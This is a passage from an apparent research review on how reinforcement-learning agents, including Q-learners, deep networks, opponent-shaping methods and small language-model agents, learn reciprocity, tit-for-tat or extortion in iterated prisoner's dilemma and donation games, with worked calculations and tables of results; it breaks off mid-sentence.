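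To test less orderly disturbances, they simulated 500 populations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates, each with 250 agents. In each population, they moved a random share of the agents, between 1% and 100%, by up to 0.01 in random directions. No agent regained the maximum p when rates were equal, while every agent did when rates varied. The proof doesn't cover these mixed disturbances, but the simulation results agree with its conclusion.

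Varied rates don't guarantee cooperation. In further runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, cooperation became more common as b/c rose. At some low values of b/c, no amount of variation produced it, and at intermediate values only the more varied populations cooperated. Small populations gave mixed results, while populations of 1,000 almost always behaved alike under the same conditions, because chance affects the spread of slopes after the collapse less in a large population.

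### Noise, pairs and the graded game

Noise in learning, like differences in learning rate, can keep some agents near tit-for-tat. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a small random change to every learning step, a population with equal learning rates also ended up near generous tit-for-tat. This makes the result more realistic, because a reinforcement learner estimates its gradient from a limited number of games, so its learning steps are always noisy.

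Noise did not lead most isolated pairs to cooperate. Of 1,000 pairs of noisy learners who played only each other, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240. The remaining 1.1%, which had started at cooperation rates between 43% and 87%, stayed near full cooperation. The pairs and populations aren't perfectly comparable, because the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 per step in the pairs and 0.01 or 0.05 in the populations. Still, there is good reason to expect them to differ, because a few steep agents in a population can survive the collapse while the majority defects and then raise the majority's cooperation, whereas in a pair only the partner's slope matters.

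The theorems also hold in the linear graded game for learners who adjust how much they give after full cooperation and after no cooperation, if both amounts stay within the same limits. They don't cover rules with a slope above 1 or curved payoffs.

The outcome also depends on which parameters a graded learner adjusts. A programmer might let it adjust its intercept and slope instead of the two ends of its response line, which changes the learning steps even though the payoffs stay the same. Take the slow learner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, whose intercept is 0.6 and whose slope is 0.3. Surrounded by defectors, it lowers its intercept to 0 and leaves its slope alone, so it ends with a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.9. Because 0.3 is below the break-even value of 0.5, this agent would no longer help to restore cooperation. Agents that start with steep slopes would keep them, but there are fewer of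 those in a random population. Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations don't show whether varied learning rates would be enough in that case.

### Q-learners that share one table

A Q-learner can switch abruptly from one rule to another when two of its estimates cross. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies strict self-play, in which both players choose their moves from the same Q-table, which covers the four possible outcomes of the last round. The motivation comes from economics, where cooperation between pricing programs means higher prices for customers.

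They proved that such a pair can start from constant defection and reach win-stay, lose-shift even if it never explores. The proof needs "optimistic" starting values, which are estimates higher than the rewards the agent has reason to expect. For b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the starting estimate must be between 0 and 9.5 for cooperating after mutual defection, and between 9.5 and 20 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must also exceed the one for defecting after mutual defection.

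These starting values meet the conditions:

| After the last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 5 | 6 |
| Both cooperated | 12 | 13 |

Defection has the higher estimate in both rows, so both players defect and earn nothing. With a correction size α of 0.1, the estimate for defecting after mutual defection shrinks a little each round, from 6 to below cooperation's 5 after 19 rounds. Both players then cooperate. But defection still has the higher estimate after mutual cooperation, so they both defect again in the next round. Bertrand and colleagues call this rule, which cooperates only after mutual defection, lose-shift. Two players who follow it alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

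While they alternate, the estimate of 13 for defecting after mutual cooperation also shrinks, because each such defection leads to a round with no reward. Four rounds later it has fallen below 12. From then on, the players also cooperate after mutual cooperation, and they keep cooperating while the estimate for doing so climbs towards 20.

Each condition prevents a different failure. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started at −1, the estimate for defecting would fall towards 0 but never below it, so the pair would defect forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started at 8, the pair would remain in lose-shift, because the estimate for defecting there settles at about 9.5.

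Sharing the table matters just as much, because both players then switch to cooperation in the same round and the first attempt immediately earns 2 points. A learner with its own table that tried cooperating against a defector would lose 1 point and become less inclined to try again. Bertrand and colleagues describe self-play as the main limitation of their analysis, although they cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperate most of the time.

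Win-stay, lose-shift is a form of conditional cooperation that differs from tit-for-tat in two cases. It cooperates after mutual defection and defects again after exploiting a cooperator, whereas tit-for-tat does the opposite in both. As in Usui and Ueda's analysis, tit-for-tat isn't a stable point of the learning process.

The proof is weak evidence that the pair learned to reciprocate. Two copies of the same table that never explore always make the same move, so they never experience a round in which one cooperates and the other defects. The pair learned when to cooperate, but it defects after such a round only because its initial policy was to always defect.

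With a little exploration, unequal rounds do occur. Bertrand and colleagues proved that if the exploration rate and correction size are small enough, the pair still leaves constant defection with high probability. But this result doesn't determine whether the pair moves to win-stay, lose-shift or to plain lose-shift, which cooperates only half of the time. In their simulations, cooperation became more likely as both settings shrank, and disappeared at an exploration rate of 0.2.

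A test with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, is better evidence that the punishment can be learned. The network first played 500 iterations against a random opponent and learned to always defect, then trained against itself. For a while it cooperated even after unequal rounds, but around iteration 6,000 it began to defect after being exploited, which completed the win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

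These results do not extend to graded actions, because the proof needs a finite table and win-stay, lose-shift has no exact graded counterpart.

### Learning which strategy to use

Actor-critic learning combines the two methods. The agent has a critic, which estimates the value of each action, and an actor, which shifts probability towards actions with above-average estimates. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a pair's strategies are stable under actor-critic learning if every action they prescribe is strictly better than the alternatives. The same test works for Q-learning with rare exploration. Usui and Ueda's conclusions about memory-one strategies, including the instability of tit-for-tat, therefore don't depend on using a Q-table.

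Exploration makes these conditions stricter. If Q-learners with b = 3 and c = 1 choose at random in 10% of rounds, win-stay, lose-shift requires a discount factor above 0.65 instead of 0.5, by Geng and colleagues' formulas. Grim, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation, is stable only for discount factors between 0.39 and 0.97. Very patient learners abandon it because cooperating after a defection may restore mutual cooperation if the partner explores in the same round.

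Constant defection is also stable, so stability alone isn't enough to predict what a pair will learn. Geng and colleagues attribute escapes from defection to the noise in small samples. The typical size of this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds per update, so learners who update on fewer rounds move between stable outcomes more easily.

In another population, each agent chooses among 100 complete reactive strategies rather than between cooperation and defection, and actor-critic learning adjusts how often it uses each strategy. With b = 5 and c = 1, agents who started by choosing at random first concentrated on constant defection, then on tit-for-tat, and then on a generous version with p = 0.99 and q = 0.24. After that, the population cycled endlessly between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and "anti-tit-for-tat", which does the opposite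 of what the partner did. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout this cycling.

This sequence resembles the path of Wolfe and Plotkin's varied-rate population, which also went through widespread defection and a concentration near tit-for-tat. But the agents here did not have to construct tit-for-tat, because Geng and colleagues included a strategy with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01 among the options, along with three other extreme strategies and 96 random ones. As with the mutants that André and Day inserted, the result shows that reciprocity spreads when it is available. It is also close to an evolutionary result, because the learning equation has the same form as the standard equation for natural selection, with an agent's probability of choosing a strategy in place of the strategy's frequency.

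The population result carries over to graded actions with linear payoffs, because it depends only on the long-run payoffs between each pair of strategies, but the results about memory-one pairs carry over only partly.

### Choosing partners instead of responses

Cooperation can also arise among learners who can't respond to what a partner did. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analysed a population in which each agent uses a policy-gradient method to learn a single number, its probability of cooperating. After each round, a fixed rule determines whether two partners stay together.

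If partners always stay together or always separate, defecting gains c in every round and has no later consequences. Russell and colleagues proved that the population then ends in constant defection. The outcome can be different under a rule called Out-for-Tat, which keeps a pair together only if both cooperated. An agent who cooperates then keeps its cooperative partners and replaces the others, so its next partner is more cooperative than average. An agent who defects always gets a random new partner. The difference in the next partner's expected cooperation equals the variance of cooperation in the population, so for games of two rounds, the average agent learns to cooperate more if

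b × variance > 2c

The right-hand side is 2c because the agent incurs the cost c in both rounds. The reverse rule, which keeps a pair together only if both defected, gives the same condition, because keeping defectors with other defectors is as useful here as keeping cooperators together. Longer games can only increase the advantage of cooperating.

If everyone cooperates with the same probability, the variance is zero and changing partners has no effect. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most one quarter, so with two rounds b must be more than 8 times c. Russell and colleagues give 4 times, which doesn't follow from their condition. Even when the condition holds, cooperation increases but doesn't become universal.

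The theorem also doesn't explain the cooperation in the paper's main simulation. There b was 3 and c was 0.1, so the condition required a variance above 0.067, but the initial variance was only 0.05. A cluster of cooperators still formed next to a cluster of defectors, probably because the randomness of learning spread the agents out. In another simulation, where all agents started with a probability of one half, larger learning steps increased the spread and allowed a cooperative cluster to form.

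As in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, selfish learners need to differ from one another before they can benefit from cooperating. The kind of cooperation is quite different, though, because each agent has a constant policy and the reciprocity lies in the rule that separates partners, which Russell and colleagues chose in advance. A constant policy has no slope to translate, so the correspondence between probabilities and graded actions doesn't help here. A graded version would first have to define how much giving counts as cooperation.

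## Simulations of naive learners in the two-action game

Most of these proofs describe idealised learners, which follow exact gradients, share a table or hardly explore. In simulations, ordinary Q-learners and neural networks rarely learn tit-for-tat from each other, partly because most of them train with only one partner.

### What one opponent can teach

A learner facing a fixed tit-for-tat partner earns at least as much by always cooperating as by playing tit-for-tat, as in the earlier Q-learner example, and a learner facing a constant defector does best by always defecting. The learner therefore has no reason to make its moves depend on either partner's.

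A conditional policy pays if the learner meets both opponents and doesn't know in advance which one it is facing. Suppose each is equally likely, games last 100 rounds, b = 3 and c = 1:

| Learner's policy | Points against tit-for-tat | Points against a constant defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 200 | −100 | 50 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 200 | −1 | 99.5 |
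| Grim | 200 | −1 | 99.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 200 | −50 | 75 |

Grim, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation, does as well here as tit-for-tat when there is no exploration. After one stray defection, though, Grim and its tit-for-tat partner defect for the rest of the game, while two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and still average 1 point a round. The argument about single opponents also holds for graded actions with linear payoffs, where a learner's best reply to a linear rule is to give everything or nothing.

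The earliest simulations fit this argument. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained Q-learners with history windows of different lengths. Some stored their estimates in tables, and others used small recurrent neural networks, which can retain information from any earlier round. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which for a patient learner means cooperating, with no need to reciprocate.

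*Oases of Cooperation* (Barnett and Burden, 2022) repeated the test with two modern methods, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Games lasted 100 rounds and used Axelrod's payoffs, and the learner saw the whole history. After training, Barnett and Burden showed the learner randomly generated histories and counted how often it chose the same move as tit-for-tat. A policy that always makes the same move scores 0.5 on this measure. Learners trained against tit-for-tat scored about 0.5 at every setting, and many had learned to always cooperate or always defect. Barnett and Burden suggest that some learned to defect because they were too slow to discover the benefit of cooperating, and meanwhile received many defections in return for their own.

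They then used an opponent that plays tit-for-tat until a random round and defects from then on. With this opponent, the learners' similarity to tit-for-tat reached 0.85. Grim would score 0.75 if all four outcomes of the last round were equally common in the test histories, so the best learners had probably acquired something closer to tit-for-tat than Grim is. Win-stay, lose-shift would score only 0.5, so a low score doesn't prove that a learner ignores its partner.

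This success depended on a narrow range of settings. PPO did best with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0.96. At the neighbouring setting of 0.0003 and 0.95, its policy was unrelated to tit-for-tat. The deep Q-networks learned to defect almost always if their learning rate was too high or too low.

### Two learners at once

Sandholm and Crites found that Q-learners had much more trouble learning to play against each other than against tit-for-tat, because each one's environment changed as the other learned. Learners with lookup tables, longer history windows and longer exploration periods did best.

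Barnett and Burden's pairs of learners also struggled to cooperate. With the full history as input, deep Q-networks learned to always defect, and PPO learners defected most of the time. Ending each game at a random round removes the argument for defecting in a known last round, but it made no difference, so learners can fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists.

When the constant defectors played each other, they looked like perfect tit-for-tat players, because each move matched the partner's last one. Only the random histories showed that they would defect whatever the partner had done.

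When Barnett and Burden shortened the window to one or five rounds, a few combinations of settings led to cooperation. PPO pairs with a one-round window cooperated at a learning rate of one millionth and a discount factor of 0.9. At ten times that learning rate, one agent learned tit-for-tat and the other learned to defect. Deep Q-networks had some success with five rounds but none with one. Barnett and Burden conclude that shortening the window to one round was by far the most effective measure. The evidence for this is thin, since they don't report repeating each setting, and Sandholm and Crites found that longer windows helped.

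Barnett and Burden also trained each agent with a fixed opponent before pairing it with another learner. Deep Q-networks that had trained with tit-for-tat cooperated at first but very quickly learned to defect against each other. Those that had trained with the opponent that eventually defects cooperated for longer, but still defected more often than they cooperated.

PPO agents with this second kind of preparation learned to cooperate with each other, but they stopped reciprocating. By the end they cooperated after about 90% of the random histories, so a constant defector could have exploited them. The argument about single opponents predicts this.

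### Patience and slow forgetting

In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of Q-learners that see only the last round. They conclude that cooperation needs "strong memory", meaning a low learning rate α. A learner with a low α updates its estimates slowly, so it forgets old experience slowly, but it still sees only the last round.

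Their main simulations used a donation game with a benefit of 1.2 and a cost of 0.2, and the learners chose at random in 1% of rounds. With a low learning rate and a high discount factor, such as 0.1 and 0.9, both learners learned win-stay, lose-shift and cooperated most of the time. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, both learned to defect. When the learning rate and discount factor were both low, the pairs mostly defected together but often returned to mutual cooperation.

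Ding and colleagues explain the limits of cooperation by considering a player whose partner has just exploited it. If the player retaliates, as win-stay, lose-shift prescribes, both defect for one round and then cooperate again. If it tolerates the defection, the partner keeps defecting in every other round. Retaliating is worth more only when the discount factor exceeds about 0.57. (Their printed formula gives 0.48 because of a sign error.) Usui and Ueda's analysis implies that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for these payoffs at any discount factor above 0.2, so the learners need much more patience than the equilibrium requires.

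The learning rate also has a limit. For these payoffs it is 0.2/(1.2 − δ²), which gives 0.51 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.28 at 0.7. Near this limit, some pairs settled for a while into a pattern where one player always cooperated and the other defected every other round. The exploiter then averages 1.1 points a round and the tolerant player 0.4, compared with 1 each from mutual cooperation. Ding and colleagues regard such tolerance as an early sign that cooperation is about to break down.

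### Q-learners and people in the same games

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared pairs of Q-learners with people who played the same repeated games in laboratories. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set to 32, 40 or 48. They combined each value of R with four discount factors, which for the human players were the probability of another round. They ran experiments with 240 participants on four of the twelve resulting games and took the human data for the rest from earlier studies.

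For each setting they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners. Exploration faded out during training, which ended once neither learner had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. They then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. With a one-round window and the standard learning settings, the cooperation rates were:

| Discount factor | R = 32: Q-learners / people | R = 40: Q-learners / people | R = 48: Q-learners / people |
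|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than the simulated learners in every game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of the twelve. Both groups responded to incentives in broadly the same way. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because the human figures include the rounds in which people were still learning, and because people changed partners between games.

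The two groups also cooperated in different ways. In the four games with the highest discount factors and R of at least 40, tit-for-tat, Grim and their variants accounted for 83% to 95% of the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues estimated from human play. For Q-learners with a one-round window, they could read the strategies directly from the tables. At a discount factor of 0.95, the shares were:

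| Strategy | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 34% | 23% | 3% |
| Always cooperate | 9% | 13% | 7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 17% | 19% | 6% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Lose-shift | 2% | 9% | 64% |
| Other | 28% | 18% | 10% |

Lose-shift is the intermediate stage in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. Two players at this stage cooperate only every other round, which explains why the Q-learners cooperated so little at R = 48, where cooperation is most attractive.

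Lose-shift isn't an equilibrium, because a player can gain by defecting when the partner cooperates. But at R = 48 this raises the player's payoff by only 2 points every other round, compared with 18 points at R = 32. This probably helps the rule survive, since a learner needs accurate estimates to notice such a small gain.

Tit-for-tat's share did not exceed 19% in any of the twelve games. Even this share is surprising, given Usui and Ueda's result that tit-for-tat is generally unstable between learners. Tit-for-tat probably persists because the learners stop exploring. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate without exploring never see a defection, so they never revise their responses to one. Kasberger and colleagues also found that tit-for-tat became less common when the learners explored more.

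### Exploration, learning rate and starting values

Kasberger and colleagues measured exploration by how often random moves alone would update each entry in the table. They compared the standard setting of about 20 times with 1,000 times. At a discount factor of 0.95, the extra exploration raised cooperation from 55% to 85% when R was 40, and from 60% to 91% when R was 48. The higher rates are slightly above the human ones. But when R was 32, the extra exploration lowered cooperation from 38% to 8%.

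When the learners explored more, the most common strategy in the games that favour cooperation became win-stay, lose-shift. Werner (2025) similarly found in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* that the most successful Q-learning programs in a simulated market learned this strategy.

The incentives explain much of the difference between the games. A player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift earns 50 and then 25, while cooperating earns R twice. With R = 32, defecting earns more at every discount factor, and thorough exploration helps the learners discover this and abandon win-stay, lose-shift. Kasberger and colleagues describe the strategy as an equilibrium in this game, which is incorrect by this calculation. With R = 40, it is an equilibrium at any discount factor above two thirds. But the extra exploration still halved cooperation at a discount factor of 0.9, from 39% to about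 20%, so the existence of this equilibrium isn't enough to keep cooperation from falling.

Ding and colleagues also found that exploration can raise or lower cooperation. They let pairs learn for 200 million rounds and then switched exploration off. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, exploration had raised cooperation when the temptation to defect was small and lowered it when the temptation was larger.

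Ding and colleagues' preference for low learning rates doesn't hold in Kasberger and colleagues' simulations. At the lowest learning rate, 0.05, about 70% of Kasberger and colleagues' learners always defected in the games that favour cooperation, compared with about 20% at higher rates. The two results are compatible if slow learners need more experience. Ding and colleagues' learners kept exploring for millions of rounds, while Kasberger and colleagues' learners gradually stopped, and the slowest may have had too little time to correct their estimates.

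Kasberger and colleagues tried several sets of starting values, from pessimistic to optimistic, and broadly the same strategies emerged. Bertrand and colleagues' proof might suggest that starting values matter more, but it concerns learners that explore little or not at all, whereas these learners explored heavily at first. At the standard learning rate of 0.15, the starting value has a weight of about 4% in an estimate after 20 updates, so early exploration can largely erase its influence.

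Extending the window to two or three rounds had a small effect on average. With standard exploration, it usually made little difference or reduced cooperation. With the extra exploration, it made outcomes more extreme. For example, at R = 48, a two-round window raised cooperation from 81% to almost 100% at a discount factor of 0.9, but lowered it from 27% to 3% at 0.75. The benefit may appear only with more exploration because a larger table has more entries to learn.

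Lengthening the window to two rounds also made tit-for-tat more common. At R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, tit-for-tat and its variants that open with cooperation rose from about 8% of the learned strategies to 31%. With a three-round window, their share fell to 14%. These shares are estimates, because the larger tables allow too many strategies to classify one by one.

### What the agent sees and whom it meets

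Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that in many early models each agent observed only its own last action. Such an agent may learn to cooperate, but it can't reciprocate, because it doesn't observe what its partner did.

The partners an agent meets affect what it learns from the same information. Kasberger and colleagues also placed Q-learners in groups of ten and gave each a new partner after every repeated game, as in the human experiments. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at a discount factor of 0.95 with R of at least 40. Lose-shift disappeared, probably because it depends on two players changing their behaviour at about the same time. Most of the remaining cooperation came from Grim, and tit-for-tat was still rare. Kasberger and colleagues point out that the groups also trained longer, which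 may account for some of the difference.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, let agents change partners even more often. They placed 32 deep Q-learners on a network, where each agent played single rounds against randomly chosen neighbours. It saw only the current neighbour's last move, which might have been against someone else. An agent that copied this move could be punishing a defection against a third party.

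The benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, and the discount factor was 0.99. With these payoffs, cooperating with a fixed tit-for-tat partner would remain worthwhile unless the discount factor fell to 0.2. Son and colleagues argue that frequent changes of partner work like a lower discount factor, because an agent has fewer consecutive rounds with partners who use the same strategy. In random networks with more than a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Cooperation was more common in sparser networks.

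The number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation. In one type of network, Son and colleagues kept the average number of neighbours fixed and rewired the links so that agents were fewer steps apart. Mutual defection made up more than 90% of interactions in some networks with an average distance below 3 steps, but less than 60% in all those with an average distance above 3.5. They suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are shorter.

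This seems to conflict with Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, where a population could reach cooperation even though every agent met every other agent. But their agents played a long game with each partner, so each partner had time to respond to what an agent did.

Son and colleagues also let agents choose their partners from the whole population. The final level of cooperation did not differ significantly whether agents saw one, five or ten of the other's past moves, but the longer histories delayed cooperation. Defectors that saw five or ten moves could tell unconditional cooperators from agents that would retaliate, which was impossible from a single move, and could exploit the unconditional cooperators until they too learned to retaliate.

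Telling agents who their opponent was had a larger effect. Mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions when they also saw only one past move, but stayed above 50% when they saw five or ten. Son and colleagues attribute the drop to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. A defector needs to find only one victim, while a cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that defects. Longer histories reduce how much cooperators have to learn, because agents can respond to what an opponent has done, whoever it is.

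## Simulations of learners that steer each other's learning

Naive learners rarely learn tit-for-tat from each other, because each treats the other as part of a fixed environment. But a learning partner adapts to how a player responds to it. If the player cooperates more when its partner does, the partner will learn to cooperate more, which benefits the player. Opponent shaping is learning that takes this effect into account. It can lead two learners to reciprocate, but it can also let one exploit the other.

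### How shaping rewards reciprocity

Suppose a partner gives a constant amount y. The learner gives p after full cooperation and q after none, so its slope is k = p − q. In a long game with linear payoffs, the learner earns by − c(q + ky) and the partner earns b(q + ky) − cy. A naive learner holds y fixed when it differentiates its payoff. Raising either p or q then reduces that payoff, so the learner lowers both.

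A partner that follows its own gradient will next change y by η(bk − c), where η is the size of its step. A shaping learner calculates its payoff after this step and also differentiates through the step. This adds a term to each adjustment:

change in p ∝ −cy + ηb(b − ck)

change in q ∝ −c(1 − y) − ηb(b − ck)

The factor b − ck is what the learner gains if the partner gives one more unit. The factor ηb is how much a steeper slope increases the partner's step. Raising p makes the slope steeper and raising q makes it flatter, so the new term has opposite signs in the two lines.

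With b = 3, c = 1, η = 0.1 and p, q and y all at 0.5, a naive learner lowers both p and q at a rate of 0.5. The shaping learner raises p at a rate of 0.4 and lowers q at a rate of 1.4, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. This holds for graded actions and, on average, for probabilities of cooperating.

Once the partner gives everything, a steep slope brings the learner no further benefit, so the learner lowers p until the slope is just above the break-even value c/b. At p = 0.4 and q = 0, the partner still does best by giving everything, but it earns only 0.2 points a round while the learner earns 2.6. A learner that shapes a naive partner can therefore move from tit-for-tat to extortion.

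### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced this method, known as LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They tested it in a donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.96, in which both players also lost 2 points every round. Each agent had a memory-one policy made up of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

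Over 50 runs with exact gradients, the probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81% for pairs of LOLA agents and 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. Most LOLA agents cooperated at the start and then copied their partner's last move, even after defecting against a cooperator, when win-stay, lose-shift would defect again. Naive learners earned almost exactly the payoff for constant defection, so the 20.8% doesn't mean that a fifth of them reciprocated. It probably arises partly because constant defectors, like tit-for-tat players, answer defection with defection. When LOLA agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, their probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to 66%.

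Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of unexpected results in machine learning, that the researchers were surprised when tit-for-tat appeared. LOLA's objective does not explicitly include reciprocity, although the extra term favours it.

Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learners. With the fixed loss of 2 points added back, mutual cooperation is worth 1 point a round and mutual defection 0:

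| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LOLA and a LOLA agent that expects its partner to use LOLA | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A player gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whether its partner uses naive learning or LOLA. Anticipating the partner's use of LOLA brought no further gain. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a tournament that included Q-learners and other older methods. But Foerster and colleagues tested only whether gradient-based learners could exploit LOLA, and they expected that other kinds of search might be able to exploit it.

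A LOLA agent also needs the partner's exact policy parameters and payoffs, and it assumes that the partner will take one naive gradient step, which is false when the partner is also a LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the partner's policy from its moves. They used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to estimate them. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

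### Shaping over many updates

LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it can't plan to cooperate for a while to gain later. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS (2022), removed this limit by treating a long series of games as a single learning problem. The partner updates its policy between games, and the shaping agent tries to maximise its total reward over the series. The agent doesn't need derivatives of the partner's learning rule, because it learns from experience how its behaviour affects later games. In its main version for two-action games, though, M-FOS still observes both players' policies.

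Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, removed that requirement too. Their method, COALA-PG, trains a recurrent neural network whose only input is the history of play across many games. It also corrects how M-FOS assigns credit, which gives too much weight to rewards in the current game. Suppose a naive partner plays 100 games in parallel and then updates its policy from the average. One move by the shaping agent has little influence on that average, but the partner will use the updated policy in all 100 of the next games. COALA-PG therefore credits the move with later rewards from every parallel game. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the M-FOS rule, the agents defected.

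*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to serve as the update rule for an agent called DUOS, which plays with a memory-one policy. After every 20-round match, the network adjusts the agent's five probabilities of cooperating based on how often each outcome occurred, how often the partner cooperated after each outcome and what the agent earned. After training, the network needs no access to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

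These methods store information about the partner's learning in different places. A COALA-PG agent needs a memory window that covers many games. LOLA and DUOS agents choose each move from the last round alone and shape their partner's learning through the update rule applied between matches. An agent with a short memory window can therefore still shape its partner's learning, as long as its update rule can use more information than its policy does.

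### One shaper and one naive learner

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether language models can shape each other's learning. Both players were copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, and chose each move by producing a single token, such as C or D. The naive agent saw a description of the game and the outcome of the last round, and updated its parameters after every 20-round game to increase its own reward. The shaping agent also saw a running count of each outcome over five consecutive games, and updated its parameters only after all five.

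Two naive agents learned mutual defection and earned 1 point each per round. When a shaping agent replaced one of them, it averaged 3.96 and its naive partner 0.10 across five training runs. The results were similar when the partner initially cooperated with a probability of about 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Giving one naive agent a summary of earlier rounds did not produce the same effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaping agent's advantage.

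The partner could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting. This exploitation is therefore more severe than extortion by a fixed strategy, under which a partner that replies optimally earns at least what it would get from defecting. Both agents cooperated at a high rate at first. The shaping agent then cut its own rate sharply, held it steady for a time to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. By then the partner probably tried defection too rarely to discover that it would earn more that way. The final scores come from games played after training, so they don't show how long a partner that kept learning would continue to cooperate.

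DUOS exploits naive learners in a similar way. With Axelrod's payoffs, it averaged 3.96 points a round, while its naive partner averaged 0.90. By the end of 50 matches, the partner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the matches with DUOS using its final policy throughout, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The final policy alone could not have taught the learner to cooperate, so DUOS first had to make cooperation rewarding and then withdraw the reward.

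Shaping can also benefit the partner if the shaping agent has a different objective. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaping agent's rewards so that its highest reward came from mutual cooperation, and left its partner's rewards unchanged. All runs then reached mutual cooperation. The naive partner averaged 2.86 points, compared with 1 when both agents were naive.

None of these experiments used graded actions. In a graded game, a shaping agent could lower its gifts slightly after each of its partner's updates instead of defecting more often. But the outcome counts that Garcia Segura and colleagues used would have no direct equivalent in such a game.

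### When two shapers cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues found that two agents that had each learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other. Linear response rules help to explain why. An extortioner gives nothing to a partner who gives nothing, so two extortioners start out giving each other very little. But each one's slope, p, is above c/b, so the other would gain by giving more. As they follow this incentive, their intercepts rise first, because p has almost no effect while the partner gives almost nothing.

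Agents need a reason to develop steep slopes, and naive learners provide one. In simulations with exact gradients and the same b = 2 and c = 1 as LOLA's game, Meulemans and colleagues found that mixed groups of naive and shaping agents learned to cooperate, while groups of only shaping agents kept defecting. In a mixed group, naive partners reward a shaping agent for making its cooperation conditional, and other shaping agents reward it for being less extortionate. In a group of only shaping agents, no agent changes during a series of games, so none can observe that reciprocity makes others more cooperative.

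LOLA pairs cooperate without any naive learners in the group because each agent simulates one. The simulated learner starts with the real partner's policy and takes naive learning steps from there. If it takes only a few steps, it still resembles the real partner, so the LOLA agent learns both to shape a naive learner and to cooperate with another LOLA agent. Meulemans and colleagues found that cooperation broke down when they increased the number of simulated steps. With 20 steps, each agent tried to extort the other rather than defecting unconditionally, and their policies succeeded in extorting a new naive learner.

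*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) replaced naive learners with fixed opponents that had randomly chosen strategies. The agents were recurrent networks that could use the entire history of a 100-round game. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one opponent with five randomly chosen probabilities. The agent wasn't told which kind of opponent it faced and had to work this out from the opponent's moves.

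Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other under two learning methods, in ten runs of each. They defected when Weis and colleagues removed the random opponents or told the agents whom they were facing. Cooperation therefore depended on the need to identify a partner during play, as it did for the simpler learners that might face either tit-for-tat or a constant defector.

To find out how cooperation arose, Weis and colleagues trained the agents in stages:

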